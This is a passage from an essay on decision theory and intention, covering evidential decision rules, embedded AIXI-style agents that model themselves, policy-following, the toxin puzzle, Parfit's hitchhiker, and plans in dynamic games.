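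A blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein shows how much this can cost. An AI that invests in the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly. The researcher sends a letter asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The researcher explains all this in the letter but doesn't say whether there is a scandal. Once the AI has read the letter, paying is a sure sign that there is no scandal and refusing is a sure sign that there is one, so EDT recommends losing $100 million rather than $150 million. But an AI that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses only $0.6 million. Both evidential theories recommend paying, because only one act is left to choose after the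 letter arrives and the theories agree about single acts.

Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by whether they "win", meaning how much utility the agent gets. They count one-boxing and petting the kitten as the winning choices and conclude that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer. But they apply this standard unevenly. People who leave the kitten alone are better off on average than people who pet it, just as one-boxers are better off than two-boxers. The argument for petting depends on holding the parasite fixed, and if we hold the contents of the box fixed in the same way, two-boxing wins. One could defend the difference by saying that the predictor responds to how the agent decides and the parasite doesn't, but that is a claim about causes or programs, and none of the three theories contains such claims.

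### Learning one distribution for everything

In these examples the agent starts with a finished model of itself. An agent that has to learn this model needs a set of hypotheses, and a natural source is AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and makes the best plan given those weights. It treats itself as standing outside the environment, like someone playing a video game.

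Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Their *joint AIXI* has hypotheses $\nu_i$ that each predict the whole sequence of acts and observations. When it considers an act $a$ after the history $h$, it weights each hypothesis in proportion to

$$w_i\cdot\nu_i(h, a),$$

where $w_i$ is the initial weight. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the agent's acts well, including the act now under consideration. Joint AIXI is therefore a version of the action-evidential theory. It doesn't condition on the later acts it plans, which Wyeth and Hutter call arguably short-sighted.

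Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple rule. Suppose it chooses 0 or 1 at each step, and its reward is always the number it chose. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequences of choices, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule whatever it chooses, because its hypotheses only have to predict the rewards. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict the choices, so a hypothesis with the right rule for rewards can lose weight by predicting the choices badly.

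Part of the trouble is technical. The probabilities in the universal distribution can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If we rescale them at each step to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever it does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

Their negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the acts. They study this worst case because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of those hypotheses describes how it chooses. In practice, joint AIXI picks its own acts and may never produce a sequence that misleads it. Nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Earlier researchers let an agent be one of its own hypotheses by giving it a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers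 questions about programs that can consult the same device.

### Agents that treat their acts as news about others

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for settings with several agents. Its *embedded Bayesian agents* have credences in *universes*, each of which describes an agent and everything around it. The agent uses these credences to predict its own next act (this prediction is the *self-model*) and to predict what it will observe given an act. It updates on both its own acts and its observations.

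The agent chooses by conditioning on each act and comparing the results, as in the action-evidential theory. Meulemans and colleagues prefer this to a causal theory because it allows new forms of cooperation and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions. These are good reasons to study such agents, but a causal decision theorist wouldn't accept either as a reason to think the agents choose rationally.

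Self-prediction isn't enough to make an agent reason this way. An earlier variant, Self-AIXI, predicts its own policy but keeps those predictions separate from its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent whose initial credences treat its policy and environment as independent chooses exactly as an ordinary agent would. Its acts give it evidence about the environment only if it thinks its policy and environment may be connected, for example because another agent runs the same program. They argue that agents should give such connections a high initial credence, because a universe with two identical agents needs a description only about half as long as one with two different agents.

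They illustrate this with repeated rounds of the twin game, played by agents who care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other 0. Both agents begin with credence $\alpha$ that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise, they think, the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool. Let $m_k$ be the credence that a policy from the pool would defect in the first $k$ rounds against an opponent who defects. After $k$ rounds in which both have defected, the credence that the other is a copy has risen to

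$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k},$$

and cooperating is better once this passes one half. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, and $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The credence goes from 0.2 to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56, so the agents defect three times and cooperate from then on. If at least a quarter of the pool consisted of policies that always defect in reply to defection, they would never start cooperating.

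An ordinary agent could also end up cooperating if it gave enough credence to the hypothesis that its environment copies its acts. It would be wrong about the causes, since its opponent is a separate agent, but its behaviour might look the same.

Some of these agents also use the self-model to plan. Such an agent looks one or a few steps ahead and assumes that it will then behave as its self-model predicts, rather than working out the best act for every later situation. As the self-model learns that the agent plans ahead, its predictions start to include that planning, so the agent in effect looks further into the future. If the number of steps is fixed, the proof that this approaches full planning needs an extra condition, which fails for the kind of universal prior that AIXI uses. The proof doesn't need that condition if the agent looks more steps ahead as time passes.

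### What convergence leaves open

Meulemans and colleagues show that these agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. For repeated games in which agents can see each other's acts, the proof makes two assumptions. The first, a *grain of uncertainty*, is the positive-probability requirement again, and an agent can meet it by giving some credence to a universe where everything is random. The second, a *grain of truth*, in practice means giving some credence to the universe the agent is in.

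A grain of truth is much harder to obtain here because the real universe contains the agent. If we add one agent's actual policy to another's hypotheses, the second agent's best response may change, and the first agent's hypotheses may not include that new response. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with reflective oracles and with a new predictor, which they prove exists, that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

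Even with both assumptions, the agents' beliefs need only be right about what actually happens. If agents observe only part of what happens and have to learn what their rewards are, then for *any* set of deterministic policies there are beliefs that make it a subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent might take $5 every day because it is sure that taking $10 would be a disaster, and never find out otherwise. This is the five-and-ten problem, except that the agent's false belief doesn't come from a logical proof. Ordinary agents with causal beliefs can make the same mistake, so self-prediction neither causes the problem nor solves it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) extends the connection to agents that learn a predictive model and use it to improve their policies. If they converge with perfect predictions, they are in a subjective embedded equilibrium,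 but their beliefs about acts they never perform are still unchecked.

The old problem of division by zero also returns once an agent has learned that it will certainly cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues define its beliefs about what happens if it defects as a limit. Suppose both twins cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. However small $\varepsilon$ gets, the other twin is certain to defect if this one does, so defecting is worth 1, cooperating is worth 2, and the agent should cooperate. But we could equally suppose that with probability $\varepsilon$ only this twin defects. In the limit both twins are certain to cooperate, just as before, but defecting is now worth 3, so the agent should defect.

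*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) makes a related distinction among three kinds of model. A model of the environment takes acts as inputs and predicts observations, and a model of the agent takes observations as inputs and predicts acts. A joint model takes no outside inputs and describes the process that the agent and its environment produce together. An agent using a joint model must therefore find out what a different act would lead to from another source, or condition on an act to which the model may assign probability zero.

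## From the decision to the act

An agent with a model of itself may predict that it will decide on one thing and do another. A busy afternoon is enough to keep a person from doing what they decided to do, as happened to the man who never got to the grocery store.

If a decision theory selects an act, the agent only has to carry it out. If it selects a policy, she has to notice which of the policy's conditions holds and then follow through on the act prescribed for that condition. The usual notation leaves out both steps.

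### Applying the policy to the observation

In programming, a *type error* is a mismatch between the kind of thing an expression needs and the kind it gets. A forum discussion asked whether policy theories contain one. riceissa (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, sorts theories by what they search through to find the best option. An act has type $A$, and a policy has type $X \to A$, where $X$ is the set of possible observations. The post quotes a formula for UDT 1.1 that has roughly this form:

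$$UDT(x) = \arg\max_{\pi} EU(\pi)$$

Here $\arg\max$ picks out the policy with the highest value. A commenter called Gurkenglas noticed that the left side is an act and the right side is a policy. riceissa agreed, since a decision theory should give an act in the end. The repair is to apply the policy to the observation:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} EU(\pi), \qquad \text{act} = \pi^*(x)$$

So the mistake was in one formula, not in the theory. McAllister's version of UDT 1.1 already looks up the act this way.

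riceissa was less sure whether the theory also needs the observation to find $\pi^*$, but guessed that it doesn't. This matters more than the notation suggests. UDT 1.1 uses the agent's original credences, so it finds the same policy whatever the agent observes. A theory that conditioned on $x$ first might find a different policy after each observation. In counterfactual mugging, it would condition on tails, select the policy of refusing, and then correctly apply the wrong policy.

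An updateless program can find $\pi^*$ and look up $\pi^*(x)$ in a single run, after receiving $x$. It doesn't have to remember a decision, only its original credences and utilities. A person who adopts a policy in the morning and acts in the evening is in a different position. If $x$ is what she *takes* herself to have observed, the value of adopting the policy is

$$\sum_s Cr(s)\sum_x \Pr(x \mid s)\sum_a \Pr(a \mid \pi, x)\cdot U(a, s).$$

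Writing $\pi(x)$ for the act assumes that the last probability is 1 for the prescribed act and 0 for the others.

The cinema-goer's policy of taking the bus on a good radio report, and otherwise reading, was worth 8. Suppose that one evening in five she forgets to turn on the radio, and reads. Adopting the policy is then worth

$$0.5\,(0.8\cdot 10 + 0.2\cdot 6) + 0.5\cdot 6 = 7.6.$$

If she always listens but mishears one report in five, she sometimes walks to the bus stop during a strike, and the value falls to 6.8. If she instead loses interest in the film after one good report in five, the value is 7.6, the same as for forgetting.

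### The interval before the act

According to Pollock, a decision always concerns a later time, whether seconds or years away. It is too late to decide whether to do something at this very instant, because a person is already either doing it or refraining.

If this is right, even when a theory selects an act, the agent still has to perform it later. Because of this delay, people can decide before working out the details. Pollock might decide to fly to Los Angeles before choosing a flight. The philosopher Michael Bratman builds a theory of intention around such cases. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he describes how people settle on partial plans, fill them in gradually, and carry them out when the time comes.

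We therefore can't infer what someone will do from her decision alone. If there is a 50% chance of a good radio report and an 80% chance that the cinema-goer remembers to listen, someone who knows her policy should be only 40% confident of meeting her on the bus.

Her behaviour is no easier to explain. If we find her at home with her book, she may have heard about a strike, forgotten to listen to the radio, or lost interest in seeing a film. She does the same thing in all three cases, but she followed her policy only if she heard about the strike.

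Pollock's point matters less in practice when the delay is short. An agent who decides to raise her arm half a second from now has little time to forget or change her mind. Her arm may still be paralysed, but that is a failure of ability, which Pollock's measure already covers.

### "If I can" and "if it rains"

People usually state their intentions without conditions. But as Ferrero points out in *Conditional Intentions* (2009), someone who says she will go to the cinema rarely means she will go no matter what. She would presumably stay at home if her child fell ill. If all ordinary intentions contain unstated conditions, Pollock's policy of trying if one can may just be an ordinary intention with its conditions stated. Other philosophers see no need for unstated conditions, since even a plain intention doesn't commit anyone to acting in every imaginable case.

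The condition "if I can" works differently from "if it rains". Suppose one woman intends to go to the cinema if she can, and another intends to take an umbrella if it rains. The first has a reason to make her condition true, so she should keep the evening free and find out when the last bus leaves. If she cheerfully agrees to work late, we may doubt that she ever intended to go. The second has no reason to make it rain, and she can keep her intention through a dry month without doing anything about it.

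Ferrero and the philosopher Kirk Ludwig disagree about what makes an intention conditional. Ludwig appeals to the agent's reasons for acting. Ferrero, in *Ludwig on Conditional Actions*, prefers a formal account but grants that the conditions affect how reasonable the intention is. Ludwig replies that we shouldn't read the reasons for an intention into its content.

To see the difference between a reason and a condition, suppose a man intends to take his umbrella because he believes it is raining, and a woman intends to take hers *if* it rains. When they find that it is dry, neither takes an umbrella. He drops his intention, but she keeps hers as a policy for the rest of the day and will act on it if the rain starts later.

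An account that appeals to reasons gives grounds to doubt that Pollock's "if" makes an intention conditional at all. Rain is the reason for wanting an umbrella, but being able to reach the cinema is not part of the reason for wanting to see a film.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes an agent who has reason to intend an act that she will not want to perform when the time comes. A billionaire will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and she would gladly accept that for a million dollars. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and she is free to change her mind after she is paid.

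| | Drinks | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to at midnight | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 |
| Doesn't intend to | a day's illness | nothing |

Whether or not she intends at midnight to drink, she does better not to drink. The best outcome is to intend to drink and then not do it, but she can't plan this, because someone who plans to change her mind in the morning doesn't intend to drink. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hitman to kill her if she fails to drink, or having a hypnotist implant the intention. She also has no evidence that drinking goes with getting the money, because either she is the first person to receive the offer or past winners drank less often than past losers.

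Kavka thinks that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. If they were commands that people give themselves, she could watch the clock and issue one at midnight. But she has every reason to *intend* to drink and no reason to drink, so she can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. Kavka compares this to belief, since people can't believe whatever they would benefit from believing.

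Kavka had made similar points about conditional intentions in a 1978 paper on deterrence. A policy of retaliating if attacked may be well worth adopting, even though there would be no good reason to retaliate after an attack. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, builds a mathematical model to find the best course of action but concludes that its recommendation is irrational. Wapner considers the model valuable for what its failure reveals about intention.

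### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a related case from Derek Parfit, a woman is stranded in the desert without money. A passing driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $100 when they arrive. Suppose he correctly predicts whether she would pay 90% of the time, and she values the rescue at $1,000,000. Her expected value is then $0.9\cdot 999{,}900 = 899{,}910$ dollars if she is someone who would pay, and $0.1\cdot 1{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}000$ dollars if she is someone who would refuse.

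Once she is in town, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing, so CDT recommends refusing. EDT does too, because she already knows she is safe and paying would give her no further evidence of it. UDT recommends paying, and riceissa uses the case to distinguish UDT from EDT.

Most people would probably pay, but perhaps for reasons the example should exclude. One commenter on a forum post about such cases objected to the assumption that he wouldn't *want* to pay somebody who had rescued him. Reputation matters too, and another commenter imagined a driver who looks up the hitchhiker online and finds that she once wrote that she would refuse to pay.

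The toxin puzzle removes these reasons, because nobody is better off if the agent drinks the toxin. The driver also wants to know what the hitchhiker will do, whereas the billionaire pays for an intention and doesn't mind if the agent later decides not to drink.

### Why an agent might follow through

She may follow through because something makes her. The hitman would have forced her to, and a disposition can have the same effect. Kavka mentions people who take such pride in keeping promises to themselves that they never release themselves from one. Such a person could win the million and would then drink. A program that looks up $\pi^*(x)$ also follows its policy because of how it works. Causes like these explain the behaviour but don't show that it is rational, since hypnosis would explain it equally well.

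She may instead decide again when the time comes and reach the same decision. This is how the woman with the umbrella follows her policy. Sophisticated planners, who adopt only plans that they expect to carry out, rely on this agreement for everything they do. It doesn't help in Kavka's case or Parfit's, because the agent can foresee that she will decide differently later. In Kavka's case she therefore can't form the intention to drink, and in Parfit's the driver can tell what she will do and leaves her in the desert.

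Adopting a plan may itself give an agent a reason to carry it out. Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice*, set out in a 1990 book, comes close to this. A resolute agent follows a plan because it was the best one when she adopted it, even if she would choose differently if she were choosing afresh now. Such agents have a practical advantage because they don't have to pay for ropes or contracts to control their later selves.

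Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a similar view as "strong resolution". It keeps the principle that a person can't rationally resolve to do something later if she expects that it will then be rational to abandon the resolution. But it judges what will be rational by how she ranked her options when she made the resolution, not when she acts. The notes object that this gives too little weight to her agency when she acts, as though she were a machine locked into a plan.

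Another problem is that if intending to drink the toxin gave her a strong enough reason to drink it, she could justify any foolish act by first intending it. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, tries to explain how following through can be rational for someone who would drop the intention if she deliberated again. On this account, a person who forms an intention expects her later self to be "swept along" by a story about herself that she is part of. That seems plausible for someone halfway through a marathon, but it is harder to see what story would lead someone to drink the toxin after she has already been paid.

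### Good dispositions and rational acts

David Gauthier's theory of *constrained maximisation*, from *Morals by Agreement* (1986), centres on dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always chooses the act with the best results for herself. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she recognises as constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else.

Suppose strangers meet in pairs, with the same payoffs as in the twin game: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. A fraction $r$ of them are constrained maximisers. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability $p$. With probability $q$, a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for one of her own kind and loses out. The average payoffs are

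$$\text{constrained: } 1 + rp - (1-r)q, \qquad \text{straightforward: } 1 + 2rq,$$

so constrained maximisers do better if

$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}.$$

If half the population are constrained maximisers, $p$ has to be more than three times $q$. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, constrained maximisers average 1.3 and the others 1.2. So the disposition is worth having only where people can judge each other's dispositions fairly well.

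Gauthier also held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, argues against this with a variation on a story of Parfit's. Tom is visibly disposed to carry out every threat he makes, whatever the harm to himself. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, and later takes a pill that makes him just as visibly disposed to ignore all threats. Tom then leaves him alone until a mental glitch leads Tom to threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat and the bomb goes off.

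Suppose Joe loses 1 unit of utility by shining the shoes and 10,000 by dying, and would face a threat every day without the pill. The pill is worth taking if Tom slips up on fewer than about one day in 10,000. But on a day when Tom does slip up, Joe could lose only 1, and his disposition makes him lose 10,000. Chappell concludes that a disposition can be desirable even if the act it produces is not rational.

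The same distinction applies to Newcomb's problem. Chappell suggests that a two-boxer would like to have the one-boxer's disposition when the predictor examines her, but doesn't envy the one-boxer's choice, because she would then like to take both boxes. *Examining boxing and toxin* (Goldstein 2003) calls this a state of torment, because the agent wants to be a one-boxer by temperament and then to have an *unplanned* change of temperament.

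A commenter used game theory to reply to Chappell, arguing that Joe wants Tom to believe Joe will follow a certain strategy, and that once Tom believes this, Joe's best response is to follow it. That is true as long as Tom makes no threats, because a policy of ignoring threats then does Joe no harm. It isn't true after the glitch, or for the hitchhiker, whose best response to a driver who has already trusted her is to keep the $100.

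Other commenters objected to a different example of Chappell's, in which a demon tortures anyone who is too rational. They said that theories such as UDT are for situations where the world responds to what agents would do, not to how agents think. That restriction is fair, but it doesn't exclude Joe's case, because Tom responds to what Joe would do.

In a 1994 paper, Gauthier himself adopted the narrower principle that an agent should continue with a plan only if she expects to do better by continuing than she would have done by never adopting it. On this principle, the hitchhiker should pay and Kavka's agent should drink, since each is better off than if she had made no such plan. Joe should give in, because ignoring the threat leaves him worse off than if he had never taken the pill. Giving in avoids the disaster, but if Joe would give in whenever a threat came, Tom could see this and would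 go back to threatening him. Joe would do better with a policy of ignoring all threats except those that come from a glitch, provided he could tell which those were.

A critic can also ask why the comparison with never having adopted the plan should matter when the time comes to act. In the afternoon, Kavka's agent can still choose whether to drink, but can no longer turn down the offer.

### Bratman's personal policies

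Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, looks for a middle position, in which adopting a policy bears on what it is rational to do later but doesn't determine it. His example is someone who likes wine with dinner but also wants to work afterwards. She prefers having one glass each evening to having two, so she adopts a one-glass policy. Halfway through dinner, she briefly prefers to have a second glass just this once. According to most theories of rationality, she should act on what she prefers at that moment.

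One of Bratman's two arguments for keeping to the policy is that policies are useful only if they are fairly stable, because people rely on them to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. A person often keeps to a policy by not reconsidering it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman says that not reconsidering is often a matter of habit, and that we should judge such habits partly by their results. If she does reconsider, there is still a presumption in favour of the policy. Bratman insists that this presumption only puts the burden of proof on the case for drinking the wine, and isn't an extra reason for refusing it.

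Normally a clear present preference meets that burden, and ignoring it would be what Bratman calls "policy worship". The exception is when she knows she would later regret giving in and be glad to have kept to the policy. People who plan care about how they will see things afterwards, so this knowledge can undermine her present preference.

Bratman's other argument is that her policy has a better claim to represent where she stands than her wish for a second glass, because the policy organises her thought and action over many evenings, while the wish affects only this one. He leaves open how the two arguments fit together.

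The test of regret separates temptation from the toxin puzzle. If Kavka's agent keeps the money and doesn't drink, she will have nothing to regret in the evening, and if she drinks, she will just be ill. Bratman's account therefore gives her no reason to drink. It gives a purely selfish hitchhiker no reason to pay either, though it may support paying if the hitchhiker would later be ashamed of cheating the driver. The test depends on how the agent will feel in the end, so it would not help Ulysses, who expects to be happy on the island.

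### Plans and behaviour in games

A player's strategy includes choices she never expects to make, such as what to order at a restaurant she won't enter. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argues that an equilibrium strategy describes both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal.

Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet argue in *Strategies and interactive beliefs in dynamic games* (2011) that a player's plan must consist of her beliefs about her own behaviour, because players don't hand their moves over to devices that carry out a strategy mechanically. Battigalli and De Vito, in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (2021), accordingly describe each player both by what she would do at every point in the game and by what she believes she will do. A player is *consistent* if the two match. She is rational if she is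 consistent and her plan is optimal given her beliefs about the others, so in this framework an agent who fails to follow through on her plan is irrational by definition.

One of their examples, with invented payoffs, shows why the separation matters. Ann can stay at home, which is worth 2 to her, or go out. If she goes out, she and Bob each choose between a Chopin concert and a Mozart concert without knowing the other's choice. If both choose Chopin, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If both choose Mozart, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Bob expected her to stay at home, but she goes out.

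Bob may take this as intentional and reason by *forward induction* that Ann would not have given up 2 to hear Mozart, so she must be going to hear Chopin, and he should go there too. He may instead think that she planned to stay at home, and to choose Mozart if she ended up going out, and that she has slipped up once but will keep to the rest of her plan. In that case he should choose Mozart. Most earlier models excluded this interpretation by assuming that players always carry out their plans. In Bocconi University's *Unexpected moves are most interesting*, Battigalli explains that an observer can now treat a surprising move as "a one-off deviation".

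Battigalli and De Vito prove that this second way of thinking leads to backward induction. Their theorem covers games with no relevant ties between outcomes, in which players move one at a time and see every move. Each player must plan optimally and believe that the others will keep to their plans from now on, whatever they have done so far. The players must also all believe this of one another. The result requires each player's beliefs about the others to be independent of her own moves, so it doesn't apply to the agents Meulemans and colleagues describe, which treat their acts as evidence about their copies.

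Roy (2005) argues that the concept of a strategy can already accommodate the intentions of ideal agents. Agents with limited reasoning ability also need intentions to help them construct the decision problem, which can be as important as finding the best move.

Treating plans as beliefs works well for players who expect to do what they have decided. It works less well for Vavova's runner, who resolves to train for a marathon although her record suggests only a 30% chance that she will keep it up. If her plan is what she believes she will do, and she is realistic, she mostly plans to give up. It also seems wrong to say that a smoker who expects to relapse is planning to. An observer needs to know these people's beliefs to predict what they will do, but must also know what they are trying to do to tell what they have decided.
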